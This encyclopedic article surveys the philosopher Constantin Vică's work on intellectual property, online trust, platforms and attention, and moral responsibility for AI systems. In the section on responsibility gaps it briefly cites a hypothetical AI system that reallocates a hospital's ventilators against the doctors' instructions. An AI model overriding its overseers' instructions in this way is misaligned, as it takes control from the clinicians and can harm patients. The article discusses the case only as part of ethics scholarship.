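# Constantin Vică: philosopher of technology at the University of Bucharest

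## Training and first work on free software, copyright and trust online, to 2016

Constantin Vică is a Romanian philosopher of technology and an associate professor at the Faculty of Philosophy of the University of Bucharest. He works in applied ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with concrete practices such as medicine, business, research and technology. Readers interested in the ethics of artificial intelligence are most likely to know him from joint papers about moral responsibility for what AI systems do, or from the Romanian government's ethics council on AI, which he joined in 2023. Both came fairly late in his career, after he had spent about a decade studying who may copy what on the web, why strangers online mostly behave decently, and whether anyone can own an idea.

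According to his official University of Bucharest biography, *Associate Prof. Constantin Vică, PhD*, Vică received his doctorate in philosophy in 2011 with a thesis on web technology and its cognitive, moral and political challenges. He was still a doctoral candidate when Eurozine, a network of European cultural magazines, published a conversation with him on online privacy. By then he had a column on books and new technologies in the magazine *Dilemateca* and had helped relaunch the website of *Dilema veche*. The conversation was about whether the state should regulate online privacy or web users should negotiate their own norms, and much of his early academic work deals with the same choice.

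### Rules that users make for themselves

The earliest item in *Lista de lucrări*, Vică's January 2016 list of his works, is a 2007 article for the art journal *Vector* whose title translates as "On a libertarian model: copyleft". Copyleft is licensing that lets anyone use and change a work, provided that they share altered versions on the same terms. The author keeps the copyright but uses it to stop others from restricting the work. Programmers developed copyleft for free software, and it needs no new legislation because people use existing property law to build a commons.

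Vică next wrote about trust online, in a 2008 paper that also appeared in Hungarian as Vică (2010), in *A bizalom és a webes technológia*. He denies that the other person's identity is the basic question in online trust. He compares the web to a motorway, where drivers of very different skill travel side by side, some of them able to hack their own cars. They keep to the rules because they would lose too much by breaking them. A driver relies on the stranger in the next lane having good reason to stay there, without trusting that stranger personally. Trust is specific to a part of the web, such as a social network or an online community, just as a traffic code is specific to a country. The explanation assumes that people have much to lose by cheating, so it gives no reason to expect fair play where a fraudster can cheat at little risk and vanish.

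In 2012 Vică and Radu Uszkai, a fellow researcher at the university's Research Centre in Applied Ethics, applied the idea of user-made rules to party politics. *How to assess the emergence of the European Pirate Parties* (Uszkai and Vică, 2012) starts from the word "piracy", which they regard as a propaganda term when rights holders apply it to copying. They point out that privateers used the same methods as pirates but had a state's permission. The Pirate Parties adopted the insult as a name. On their account, people online had come to treat file sharing as normal, whatever copyright law required, and the parties wanted the law to follow this social norm.

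Uszkai and Vică compared the programmes of the Swedish, German, Swiss, British and French pirate parties. All five wanted weaker copyright and patents, strong privacy and open government, though the Swedes would have cut copyright to five years and the British to ten. They differed more on economic questions. The German party asked for free public transport and a guaranteed income, while the Swedish one leaned towards the free market. Uszkai and Vică therefore proposed measuring attitudes to digital rights separately from the left–right scale. They also predicted that the parties would move from their niche towards the median voter, would never settle wholly on the left or the right, and would quarrel so much as a result that a common European pirate politics would be impossible. Party programmes are weak evidence for such forecasts, and Uszkai and Vică present the paper as a research agenda,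 with interviews and statistical work still to come.

Vică also published a chapter on the ethics of search engines in 2014, "Against searching on the world wide web". Its subtitle refers to the death of the *kybernetes*, the Greek steersman from whom cybernetics takes its name. Chapters on free software and on open data followed in 2015.

### Can anyone own an idea?

Vică objects to the word "property" in "intellectual property", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intellectual Property* defines as non-physical property that comes from original thought. In a 2010 paper on software and authorship, he argued that it is wrong to give intellectual property the features of physical property. He returned to the point in *Intellectual Property, Globalization, and Left-Libertarianism* (2015), where he calls intellectual property a "category mistake", meaning something put in a category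 where it does not belong. Everyone can still sing a tune after one person sings it, whereas a loaf that one person has eaten is gone. Land and bread are scarce by nature, but tunes are scarce only because the law makes them so.

The 2015 paper contains his fullest argument on the subject. It rests on left-libertarianism, a theory of justice that combines a strong right of each person over himself or herself with an equal claim of everyone on the natural world. Set out step by step, the reasoning is this:

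1. Each person owns his or her own body and mind. This original right includes control over their use and protection against loss without consent.
2. Everyone has an equal original claim to resources that nobody owns yet. Whoever takes more than an equal share owes compensation to the rest.
3. Ideas, data and information belong among these unowned resources. An author contributes an expression, a particular form given to ideas.
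4. Nobody creates from nothing. Every work draws on language, on earlier knowledge and on other people's works.
5. A right in a finished work thus comes from labour applied to a common stock. It is a derived right.
6. Where a derived right clashes with an original one, the original right wins.
7. Strong intellectual property rights do clash with original rights, because to control the use of a published idea is to control what other people do with their minds, bodies and belongings.

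Vică concludes that intellectual property deserves weaker enforcement than original rights and should expire sooner than physical property. He wants copyright to end when the author dies, instead of seventy years later. Orphan works, whose authors nobody can trace, would pass into the public domain. So would inventions that a patent holder does not exploit, well before the usual twenty years end.

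Vică draws much of his support from John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher whom defenders of copyright also often cite. Locke held that people acquire property by mixing their labour with unowned things, provided that they leave "enough, and as good" for others and let nothing spoil. Vică emphasises these two conditions. On the first, he follows the legal scholar Wendy Gordon in arguing that a new work changes the culture in which everybody has to live and think, so a ban on reusing it leaves later creators worse off than before. On the second, he argues that although ideas do not rot, a monopoly wastes every use of an idea that its owner neither makes nor permits.

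The step from "derived" to "weak" proves less than it seems to. A house is also the product of labour and common resources, and on the theory Vică adopts, a dead person's possessions return to the common stock just as a dead author's copyright does. Being derived therefore cannot be what makes intellectual property weaker than ownership of a house. The argument must therefore rest on the claim about controlling other minds, which fits patents better than copyright. A patent binds even an inventor who reached the same result independently, while copyright is usually understood to cover an expression and leave anyone free to put the idea differently. Vică grants that the line between ideas and expressions is open to dispute, and that the clash with other people's freedom is worst with patents. His most vivid example does concern expression, though. Someone who has learned a text by heart carries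 it in memory and still may not freely pass it on.

### Patents and the climate

Vică had already criticized patents three years earlier, in a paper on technologies that reduce greenhouse gas emissions. *Climate Change, Intellectual Property, and Global Justice* (Ștefănescu and Vică, 2012) begins with a syllogism. Climate change obliges states to cut emissions and to produce climate-friendly technologies. Those technologies bring intellectual property obligations, namely patents. So climate change commits states to patent protection. That commitment holds only under present law, which suits the argument because Ștefănescu and Vică want the law to change.

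Their moral case has three further premises. First, poor countries did least to cause global warming and will suffer from it first, while almost 80 per cent of patent applications come from rich countries such as Japan, the United States and Germany. Second, they take from the philosopher Thomas Pogge the principle that rich states have a negative duty. Before these states owe anyone help, they must stop imposing rules that harm the poor. Third, taxpayers finance much of the research on clean technology, but companies patent the results and keep the profit. Ștefănescu and Vică conclude that the world should treat these technologies as public goods. States would set up a common pool under an international agreement and use it to pay for development and distribution. Ștefănescu and Vică prefer this to compulsory licensing, in which a government overrides a patent for a fee, because no court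 would have to decide what an invention is worth.

The argument depends on an empirical question, whether patents hold back clean technology. John Barton of Stanford had studied solar, wind and biofuel companies and did not blame patents. Ștefănescu and Vică call his study biased and claim, without offering evidence, that the tariffs he pointed to are a by-product of patenting. They also report that new technology can take from five to fifty years to spread to developing countries because of differences in skills, infrastructure, prices and regulation, and they accept that the basic science of the field is mostly common knowledge. Free patents would do little about any of that, which weakens their case. Their best example is wind power, where they argue that companies keep newcomers out of the market by patenting small improvements to the ancient idea of the windmill.

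### "A moderate critic"

Both papers raise the question of who will pay for new work if anyone may copy it. The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the classic statement of this problem in 1962, arguing that information does the most good when it is free, but that nobody then has a financial reason to produce it. Ștefănescu and Vică offer their public pool as an answer. Vică does not address the problem in the 2015 paper, where he admits that his silence on what motivates creators may be a fault.

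He conceded more to copyright during the Covid-19 pandemic, in an interview with Ionela Ghețe for the Romanian cultural association A.C. Contrasens. He describes himself as "a moderate critic of intellectual property" and accepts that authors need it as a motive. He says copyright chiefly benefits producers and intermediaries, who control the cultural markets and sometimes use it against authors, but that without it authors would be worse off, "at the mercy of their employers". So his complaint is mainly about the people who exercise the right. He still regards copyright as a disguised privilege with pre-democratic origins, which recalls his earlier papers' account of French kings granting monopolies to a few favoured printers and booksellers.

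He makes no such allowance for science. He told Ghețe that scientific knowledge is communal and that discoveries come more easily when everything is open to view. Art, in his view, is less collective, depends less on earlier knowledge and has less of a duty to serve the general welfare. In *Lumea e o mare rețea. Pandemie, Internet și instituții*, he applied the point about science to the pandemic, finding the ethics of open source more useful than artificial intelligence for its scientific and technological problems.

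The distinction fits poorly with the 2015 argument, in which novels and patents alike drew on a common stock and owed it the same debt. It also makes Arrow's problem most serious for him in the field where he concedes least. A university pays its physicists whether or not they hold copyright in their articles, so they lose little by publishing openly. But openness alone will not give a company a reason to begin spending heavily on testing a drug. Vică's best reply remains the public funding proposed in the climate paper, which depends on governments' willingness to pay. ICUB's *Constantin Vică*, a staff profile at the university's research institute, still includes intellectual property among his fields.

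### Solcan's papers and a first step towards robots

Vică also helped to preserve the work of Mihail Radu Solcan, whom the University of Bucharest biography describes as Romania's first philosopher-programmer, a polyglot and a polymath. In 2015, Vică, Mircea Flonta and Emanuel-Mihail Socaciu edited a memorial volume of more than 400 pages, *Filosofia științelor umane* ("Philosophy of the Human Sciences"). His chapter discusses the philosophy of computing and why the computer is more than a tool for research in the humanities. In 2019, he co-edited Solcan's diary for 2007 to 2013, *Vremuri noi, vremuri vechi* ("New Times, Old Times").

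By then his interests had begun to shift from information to machines. In 2016 he co-wrote a paper on assistive robots in dementia care, where the robots deal directly with patients who may not always be able to give or refuse consent. His speaker's biography for the talk *Philosophy and the mysteries of technology* lists the ethics of robots among his main fields, along with the critique of intellectual property.

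## The Research Centre in Applied Ethics and the work on the internet and the mind, since 2017

From 2017 to 2023 Vică was deputy director of the Research Centre in Applied Ethics (CCEA), part of the Faculty of Philosophy in Bucharest. The centre runs research projects, teaches, and organises public discussion of moral questions. According to Agerpres' *Comunicat de presă* (2026), a press release from the centre, its staff are working with universities in Graz, Zurich and Kraków on what chatbots should and should not tell people. The centre also scheduled a workshop for November 2026 on responsibility in communication between people and chatbots.

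Vică was also the centre's online editor, and from 2019 to 2023 he headed the faculty's master's programme in applied ethics. The University of Bucharest lists five courses he teaches at the faculty. Two are on the ethics of technology, one of them specifically on cognitive technologies. The others cover the ethics and politics of new technologies, morality in business and computing, and the philosophy of history and the future. From 2014 to 2023 he also taught Digital Culture at SNSPA, a Bucharest university for political studies and public administration.

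In 2018 he published a free handbook in Romanian, *Etică și integritate academică* ("Academic Ethics and Integrity"), written with Emanuel-Mihail Socaciu, Emilian Mihailov, Toni Gibea, Valentin Mureșan and Mihaela Constantinescu. A second edition followed in 2023.

### The co-authors

Vică has written most of his papers since 2017 with others, usually with some of the same five people.

Mihaela Constantinescu has been a lecturer at the faculty and executive director of the CCEA since 2021. She specialises in moral responsibility and, according to her *Curriculum Vitae*, wrote her doctorate on the responsibility of organisations before turning to machines. Cristina Voinea works on digital ethics, especially the effects of social media on users. She was at the Bucharest University of Economic Studies in 2020 and had moved to the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics by 2024. Emilian Mihailov,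 of the Bucharest philosophy department, works on bioethics and human enhancement.

Radu Uszkai has taught at the University of Economic Studies since 2018 and has published an introduction to the ethics of copyright, according to his application for a lectureship there (Academia de Studii Economice, *Fişa de verificare a îndeplinirii standardelor pentru ocuparea postului de lector universitar*, 2024). Emanuel-Mihail Socaciu, who edited the Solcan memorial volume with Vică and Flonta, writes on ethics and political theory, including intellectual property and compulsory vaccination.

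| Year | Subject of the joint work | Vică's co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | European pirate parties | Uszkai |
| 2019 | Intellectual property after the digital turn | Socaciu |
| 2019 | AI, robots and the ethics of the future | Voinea |
| 2020 | The internet as cognitive enhancement | Voinea, Mihailov, Julian Savulescu |
| 2021 | Diplomacy and the ethics of AI | Voinea, Uszkai |
| 2021–2022 | Responsibility for AI; children's friendships with robots | Constantinescu, Uszkai, Voinea |
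| 2022 | Robots in education | Constantinescu, Uszkai |
| 2023 | Online moral outrage | Mihailov, Voinea |
| 2024 | Social media and attention | Voinea, Lavinia Marin |
| 2024 | Neurotechnology and authenticity | Cristian Iftode, Alexandra Zorilă, Mihailov |

Mihailov took part in the papers about the mind and Constantinescu in those about responsibility, while Voinea worked on both.

### "Post-truth" and the demand for reasons

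After the Brexit referendum and the election of Donald Trump in 2016, many commentators used "post-truth" to describe politics in which emotions count for more than facts. Iancu (2017), in *Post-adevăr și „Fake news“. De la tribalizare la filtre*, asked Vică what use the word had. He answered that it had none in philosophy. A statement about the world, he said, is true, false or not yet known to be either, in which case people should suspend judgement. "Post-truth" adds no further possibility, since what is untrue is false.

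He also rejected the history that the word implies. He said politics had always been about interests and power, so there had been no earlier age of truth. He also argued that what facts show had always depended on how social scientists select and interpret them. He had searched a database of 190 constitutions and found the word "truth" in only 30, few of them from established democracies. This is curious evidence, because a constitution can protect a free press and independent courts without mentioning truth.

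He thought that democracies were losing the habit of asking people to justify themselves in public. On his account, anyone who takes a position in a liberal society owes others a justification that they can recognise as one, even if they think it is a bad one. He argued that the internet weakens this habit because people online face more information than they can sort, so they leave the sorting to software. The software uses their past behaviour to predict what they like, then shows them more of it. Inside this "filter bubble", a person rarely meets anyone who would ask for reasons, and so stops looking for reasons. Vică compared the user to a music box that always plays the same tune because its teeth are copied from the user's own shape.

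Disinformation spreads easily among people who have stopped checking. Vică thought its purpose was to make them reluctant to believe anything, rather than to make them believe something false. He compared it to the shell game, an image he borrowed from the philosopher Michael Patrick Lynch. A swindler hides a ball under one of three cups, and the player, who cannot win, eventually concludes that everything is a trick. Someone who feels that way about politics does not take part in it, and no longer trusts even the experts everyone has to rely on.

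Vică gave no direct evidence for this view of what disinformation is for. He cited the economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow, who calculated that a single fake story would have needed the persuasive power of 36 television advertisements to swing the 2016 American election. Their estimate makes mass persuasion look unlikely, but it does not show that the stories produced cynicism instead. Vică also said that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had succeeded by sending voters messages that matched their convictions, which should make people more certain of their views. His answer was that people disappointed by the shell game settle for the first thing that fits what they already believe. This is plausible, but testing it would take surveys of the same people over time.

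His remedy came from his earlier work on free software. He wanted online services to stop depending on advertising, and he wanted the internet to be run as a commons, the way volunteers run Wikipedia. He suggested social networks in which each member's computer acts as its own server, and competition laws to make room for them.

### Does the internet make people think better?

In 2020 Vică and his colleagues studied how the same flood of information affects the individual mind. Cognitive enhancement means improving memory, attention or reasoning in healthy people with drugs, devices or other means. Some philosophers include older inventions such as writing and arithmetic, and several had ranked the internet among the most important enhancements. Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg called the web and email "among the most powerful kinds of cognitive enhancement software". Allen Buchanan stressed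 that people could now look up whatever they needed at any time. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu thought connecting minds and information online was the most realistic route to substantial enhancement.

In *The Internet as Cognitive Enhancement* (2020), Voinea, Vică and colleagues, including Savulescu, disputed this view, which Savulescu had helped to make popular. They challenge the assumption that more information leads to more knowledge. Information becomes knowledge only when somebody finds it, compares it with other information and takes it in, and they argue that three features of the internet hinder this process.

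**Information overload.** The brain can handle only a limited amount of information at once. Short-term memory, for example, holds about seven items. More information improves a decision up to a point, after which each new piece makes it worse. People then take shortcuts, such as keeping what suits their worldview or whatever reached them first. A library helps its readers because trained staff have organised its contents. Online, companies leave most of this work to secret algorithms that favour whatever holds attention or sells advertising.

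True and false pages look much alike on a screen, so readers lose the usual signs of reliability. Voinea and her co-authors cite a study of Twitter by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral, who found that users were 70 per cent more likely to retweet falsehoods than truths, probably because false stories are more often new and people enjoy being the first to pass on news.

Companies use persuasive design to exploit psychological weaknesses in the people who use their services. Voinea and her co-authors use a model by the behaviour researcher B. J. Fogg, in which a designer needs to give people a motive, make the action easy, and supply a trigger. On social media, the motive is often the wish for acceptance, the action takes one click, and the trigger is a notification that someone has tagged the user in a photo. An endless feed keeps people scrolling because something rewarding appears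 only occasionally. The distraction can pull people away from the task at hand. Over time, it can also pull them away from what they value and weaken the abilities they need to set goals.

They are more cautious than Vică was in 2017 about echo chambers, the closed circles in which like-minded people confirm one another's beliefs. They accept that other writers have exaggerated the effects of echo chambers, and they report that social media also show users many opposing views. This weakens his earlier explanation of why people stop giving reasons, because filters cannot be the whole cause if users meet disagreement online and still do not argue properly.

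They propose three remedies, which they want people to use together:

1. Schools and universities should teach information literacy, meaning how to judge sources and how companies profit from attention. Lessons in efficient searching are not enough.
2. Large and varied groups of users should label and rate sources. Groups do this well when their members judge independently, because individual errors then cancel out, and badly when the members copy one another.
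3. Each user should have an AI companion that learns what he or she finds useful, retrieves it, and warns of manipulation. Its code must be open, so that users and volunteers can check what it does.

They conclude that the internet, as companies now run it, "currently fails to enhance cognition", but they call it a malleable technology that people could rebuild. Vică likewise wrote in his essay on the pandemic that summer that the internet was "not (yet)" an instrument of cognitive enhancement. However, the three problems do not depend equally on present designs. A company that did not rely on advertising would have little reason to keep its users scrolling, but even a well-catalogued web would not enlarge short-term memory.

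Even the claim about the present goes beyond the evidence. Voinea and colleagues describe several ways the internet can harm thinking, but to show that it fails overall they would have to weigh the harm against the benefits, for instance by comparing how well people solve problems with and without it. They say they looked mainly at social networks and similar platforms, and someone reading in a digital library meets far less of what they describe. Bostrom and Sandberg gave the internet credit for what people can do while using it, whereas Voinea and her co-authors ask whether users themselves become better at finding, comparing and absorbing information. Both sides could be right, because the internet might greatly improve a person's work without making that person any cleverer.

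The AI companion is the weakest of the remedies. A program that fetches what its user has trained it to treat as useful could easily become another of the personal filters that Vică criticised in 2017. Opening the code would let people look for hidden surveillance, but it would not stop users from training the program to agree with them. People now ask chatbots for advice, but the companies that own the best-known ones, such as ChatGPT, keep their code closed, so the condition the paper stressed most has not been met.

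### Platforms in the place of institutions

The lockdowns of 2020 moved much of social life onto these platforms within weeks. In *The World Is a Big Network. Pandemic, the Internet and Institutions* (2020), Vică asks how far people can rely on the internet and how far they should trust it, a distinction he takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. People can rely on something that works, as they did on video calls that spring, without believing that whoever runs it has their interests at heart.

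He uses "institutions" to mean the rules of the game in a society, from marriage and money to friendship. Such rules normally grow out of people's repeated dealings with each other or come from an authority they accept as legitimate, but during the lockdowns many came from the code of private platforms. Vică calls these rules surrogates, because neither custom nor legitimate authority produced them. He calls them simulacra when people use them to recreate their old routines, as in the online bars that opened that spring. He writes here that users, whom platforms have turned into data, are malleable, whereas in the cognitive enhancement paper it was the internet that was malleable.

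His main example is teaching. Drawing on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, he argues that students acquire skills as well as knowledge, and that they do so by practising with others and committing themselves to a shared effort, both of which are hard to achieve through a screen. Teachers spoke to rows of switched-off cameras, and some pupils had no computer at all. His best solution was to have his students write more. Vică admits that his evidence about alienation was anecdotal and that the isolation of lockdown may have been to blame. A few weeks of improvised lessons are a poor test of online education, and he leaves open the possibility that better technology might make it work.

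Vică concludes that people could largely rely on the internet in the crisis but should not trust it or hand their institutions over to it. He insists that the internet's present state is an accident of history and that people could still change it.

### Outrage, attention and neurotechnology

The later papers return to how platforms affect their users. In a 2023 paper on moral outrage online, Mihailov, Voinea and Vică argue that outrage can divide people but can also bring about moral reform. They think anger at someone who has harmed others is less divisive than anger at someone who has been disloyal to a group or broken a rule of purity.

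A year later, Voinea, Marin and Vică (2024) compared social media to slot machines. They introduced the term "attentional scaffold" for any designed thing that systematically directs a person's attention, for good or ill. A reminder of a colleague's birthday is a beneficial scaffold. A hostile scaffold works against its user for someone else's benefit, usually its maker's, as a slot machine benefits the casino. Both slot machines and social media give rewards at irregular intervals, which makes a habit hard to break. On social media the rewards are striking posts and other people's approval. Because anger and fear hold attention especially well, the same mechanism helps outrage spread through whole groups. In the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Social Media Platforms as Digital Slot Machines*, Voinea presents this work as a step back from AI to an older and neglected problem.

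The comparison is strongest on the mechanism. Voinea, Marin and Vică cite an analysis of more than a million posts by over 4,000 people, whose posting followed the pattern that psychologists expect from reward-seeking. The comparison is weaker on harm. They quote surveys in which only about 36 per cent of American teenagers and 32 per cent of adults said that they spent too much time on social media, and they accept that some users resist the temptation and use the platforms for their own ends.

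Their appeal to intention also raises a difficulty. They say a hostile scaffold differs from one that does harm by accident because its maker meant it to exploit people. Yet they write that the algorithms are not made to hook anyone and only search for whatever increases engagement. They could reply that a company that knows many users regret the time they spend, and keeps maximising it, is no longer doing harm by accident. Whether a platform is hostile would then depend on what its managers know, not only on its design.

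Neurotechnology influences the mind physically. In *Experimental and relational authenticity*, Iftode, Zorilă, Vică and Mihailov (2024) ask whether people can remain authentic when an intervention in the brain changes their personality. Philosophers have usually understood authenticity as discovering or creating oneself. The four add an experimental side and a relational side, and argue that both are decisive for a person's narrative identity, the story by which people understand themselves over time. A treatment that alters someone's character therefore also alters how they understand their past and future.

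## Who answers for what an AI does: the joint papers since 2021

Suppose a hospital uses a self-learning program to read chest scans. Its makers tested it thoroughly, the regulator approved it, and for months it has found more tumours than the hospital's specialists. Then it marks a patient's scan as clear. The radiologist sees nothing wrong either and sends the patient home, but the patient has a tumour, which grows until treatment can no longer help. The program had learned a misleading pattern from its training scans that no test available at the time would have revealed.

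The patient's family may find nobody they can fairly blame. The makers did not write the faulty rule, since the program worked it out from data, and the radiologist had good reason to rely on the result. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a self-learning machine causes harm and no human seems to have had enough control or foresight to deserve the blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004. According to a summary by 4TU, an alliance of Dutch technical universities, he argued that society must either keep using learning systems and stop holding people responsible for what the systems do, or keep human responsibility and give the systems up. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* adds that there is no culprit to find, at least until society creates a new way of holding someone accountable, for instance by passing a law.

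Vică worked on this problem with Mihaela Constantinescu, Cristina Voinea and Radu Uszkai in CoMoRe, a project on collective moral responsibility that Constantinescu led in 2021 and 2022 on a grant of 85,000 euros. Writing later for SEFI, the European Society for Engineering Education, he described its conclusion as negative. He wrote that nobody will be able to make AI systems accountable any time soon, however efficient or explainable they become, and that "responsibility remains a purely human affair".

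### Why a good diagnostician is not yet a moral agent

The project's best-known paper won the University of Bucharest Senate's Grand Prize and its prize for the most prestigious humanities article of 2022. In the university's 2023 interview with the team, *De câțiva ani am construit, la Centrul de Cercetare în Etică Aplicată*, Constantinescu said that the humanities had never won the Grand Prize before.

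*Understanding responsibility in Responsible AI* (Constantinescu, Voinea and colleagues, 2021) starts from a traditional reading of Aristotle, on which people are responsible for an action if they knew the relevant facts and chose freely. AI makes both conditions hard to establish, because many people and pieces of software contribute to each result.

Most guidelines try to solve the problem with principles, and some researchers hope to program a moral theory into the machine. The four philosophers object that a fixed set of rules gives no answer when duties conflict, and that it turns ethics into box-ticking, so that people overlook their own role. They also point to the Moral Machine experiment, in which people around the world chose whom a driverless car should save. Answers differed between three large groups of countries, with people in the Southern group, for example, showing a stronger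 preference for saving the young than those in the Eastern group.

They prefer Aristotle's approach, which begins with character. He distinguished ethical virtues, such as courage and generosity, from dianoetic virtues, or virtues of thought. People acquire ethical virtues by practice, which gradually shapes their desires. The dianoetic virtues include scientific knowledge, technical skill and practical wisdom, which is the ability to judge what a particular situation requires. A generous person without practical wisdom will give the wrong things to the wrong people. A radiologist with practical wisdom might notice that one clear scan isn't enough to rule out illness in a patient who has been coughing for so long.

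Constantinescu and her co-authors accept that an AI could have the virtues of thought that come from study. But they say it lacks practical wisdom, which takes practice in particular situations and is necessary for the ethical virtues. An AI also lacks appetite and desire, from which the ethical virtues develop. The program in the hospital may therefore read scans superbly and still not be blameworthy for missing a tumour.

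The subtitle mentions a "hard problem of context", which the paper never defines. The phrase presumably means the difficulty of telling which features of a situation matter when no rule specifies them.

The contrast between study and practice is the weak point of the argument, because machine learning looks more like practice. The program improves by working through many particular cases and being corrected. Some philosophers, including Don Howard and Ioan Muntean, think machines could develop virtues in a similar way. The point about desire is stronger. A program can read a million scans without caring whether any of the patients lives, and reading more would not obviously make it care.

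Constantinescu and colleagues then recommend ethical counselling throughout development, training with stories and thought experiments, and university courses that combine engineering with the humanities. They also ask companies to change, because people can hardly become virtuous in an immoral environment. They concede that even virtuous developers cannot guarantee that every decision of a learning system will be ethical, but argue that it would be a mistake to reject a useful remedy because it is imperfect. This is reasonable advice for a hospital trying to prevent future harm, but it leaves the family of a patient already harmed without an answer about who is to blame.

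### A test of moral responsibility

The same four philosophers gave a more exact account in *Blame It on the AI?* (2022). They set four conditions for moral responsibility:

1. **Causation.** The agent brings about the outcome by doing something, or failing to do something, that it initiates and controls.
2. **Freedom.** It acts on its own will and intention, without physical or psychological coercion.
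3. **Knowledge.** It knows the relevant details of the situation, as far as anyone could reasonably expect.
4. **Deliberation.** It can weigh the moral significance of acting and of not acting.

The conditions come from Aristotle's list of excuses. He does not blame a crew whose ship the wind carries off, or someone who offers a thirsty person a drink without knowing it is poisoned. In some cases he also excuses a man who does wrong because a tyrant threatens his family. Children and animals escape blame because they cannot deliberate.

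The order of the conditions matters because something must be able to act before it can act wrongly. Causation and freedom make something an agent, but it also needs knowledge and deliberation to be a moral agent. An entity must fully meet all four conditions to count as one, though an ordinary adult may fall short on a particular occasion and deserve less blame for it. The four researchers drew the test as a flowchart and wrote it in simple code. Vică told the University of Bucharest that it could serve as a filter for evaluating machines and a rule of thumb for the people who build them, but that it applied only to specific actions in specific contexts.

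They test it on an artificial moral advisor, an AI system meant to help a person make better moral decisions. They consider the version proposed by Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu, which learns a user's values from the user's answers to questions. In a case adapted from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, Adam has to decide whether doctors should treat his father, who is in a coma after a car crash. Treatment might give his father ten more years of life, in poor health. Without it he will die, and his organs will save three people. Adam asks an app and does what it suggests.

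| Condition | Why the advisor fails |
|---|---|
| Causation | Adam set the purpose, opened the app and gave the doctors his decision |
| Freedom | Its training data and Adam's stated values fix what it can recommend |
| Knowledge | It relies on what Adam tells it and has no life experience to suggest what else to ask |
| Deliberation | It has no moral experience or character, and so no practical wisdom |

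Adam is therefore fully responsible for what happens to his father. The radiologist would also be fully responsible if she had doubts about the scan and asked an advisor whether to order another one, which would take someone else's appointment.

Rather than telling people to avoid such apps, the paper recommends an advisor that asks questions, lays out the likely consequences and leaves the decision to the user. Someone who uses one acts with better knowledge, and so deserves more blame for a bad decision and more praise for a good one. This seems to give people a reason not to consult an advisor. One possible answer comes from Aristotle, who holds that a drunk man who does not know what he is doing is still to blame, because his ignorance is his own fault. The same could apply to a radiologist who avoids advice to have an excuse later.

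Whether people would stay in charge of their decisions is partly an empirical question. Wolff's dissertation at the University of Regensburg reports four studies of moral advice in which AI and human advisors were about equally persuasive. In one study, participants made a decision, received advice and decided again. They changed their minds much more often when the advice contradicted their first decision. So an advisor does more than supply information, but so does a friend, and we still hold people responsible for what they do on a friend's advice. Voinea and Uszkai have since returned to the design of these systems with Ethan Landes. Their paper *Rage Against the Authority Machines* argues that an advisor improves people's motivation when it inspires them to act morally, but not when it merely tells them what to do.

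### Does the gap close?

The test is also meant to apply to people, which creates a problem for the paper's conclusion. The makers of the scan-reading program and the radiologist acted freely and contributed to the death, but they could not have known about the misleading pattern, so they fail the knowledge condition and have an excuse. Showing that a machine cannot be responsible does not show that some human is. *Blame It on the AI?* nonetheless concludes that responsibility always lies with the humans who rely on an advisor, and leaves the question of how to divide it among them for other work.

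The best reply is again that ignorance can be culpable. Nobody could have predicted this particular error, but the hospital knew that a learning system would sometimes make errors that nobody could predict. It chose to install one anyway, and it can answer for that choice and for how carefully it planned for mistakes. But if it planned well, it has done nothing wrong, and the responsibility gap remains.

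That may be no great loss. In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) call those who think existing institutions can absorb the uncertainty "deflationists". Patients have always died from causes nobody could foresee, such as an unknown allergy to a properly prescribed drug, and a fund can compensate their families without finding anyone guilty. This argument is persuasive for rare accidents, but less so if hospitals hand thousands of decisions to machines, because deaths that are nobody's fault would then become a regular result of a policy somebody chose.

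Another approach is to spread responsibility. Constantinescu told the University of Bucharest that responsibility for AI is shared across a network of people, organisations and institutions, and that organisations matter most because they have more influence over design and use than any individual. She developed this idea in a 2025 article on organisations and large language models, written with the business ethicist Muel Kaptein.

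Tibebu and Shemtaga give a mathematical reason for thinking in this way. They examine schemes that divide responsibility among individual agents, and require four things of them:

- Nobody is responsible without having contributed to the outcome.
- Nobody's share exceeds what that agent could have foreseen.
- At least one agent has more than a trivial share.
- The shares together cover the whole outcome.

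They prove that no scheme can meet all four once the AI agents are autonomous enough and people and machines influence one another in a loop. Roughly, each participant can foresee so little that the permitted shares no longer add up to the whole. More oversight or auditing helps only if it also reduces the machines' autonomy.

The theorem holds within their formal model, and they checked it on 3,000 simulated groups. Their own example is a system that reallocates a hospital's ventilators against the doctors' instructions. The scan reader would be closer to that example if it retrained on diagnoses it had influenced.

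Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest shared arrangements instead, and mention the legal rule that lets a court hold several defendants liable together for a harm it cannot divide between them. That would get the family its money. But the Bucharest papers are about blame, and making the manufacturer and the hospital pay together does not show that either deserves it. Tibebu and Shemtaga also cite evidence that ordinary people already assign part of the responsibility to AI systems, but on the 2022 test nobody would bear that part.

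### More capable agents and the case for AI personhood

The advisor in the 2022 paper was an app that only responded to questions. Newer AI agents break a goal into steps, choose their own tools and keep a memory of earlier dealings with people. These abilities bear most directly on the knowledge condition. An agent with access to hospital records could look up the patient's history without someone typing it in. According to the paper, even a better-informed advisor would lack the personal history that people use to judge what is relevant. A record of past cases is not the same as a life, but the paper's claim is harder to defend for a system that has kept a record of its own cases for years.

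The freedom condition was doubtful from the start. The paper compares an AI advisor to a voter under threat, because the advisor's data limit its options, and contrasts it with a voter who has only read a newspaper article. But upbringing limits people's options too, and a system trained on very broad data resembles the threatened voter less than an app built around one user's preferences does.

On causation, the four argue that humans always set the original purpose. An agent that chooses its own intermediate goals makes that purpose more distant but does not remove it. Greater capability affects the deliberation condition least, if deliberation requires caring about the outcome as well as reasoning well about it. As agents improve, the humans do worse on the test because they control and foresee less. More capable agents may therefore widen the gap without becoming responsible themselves.

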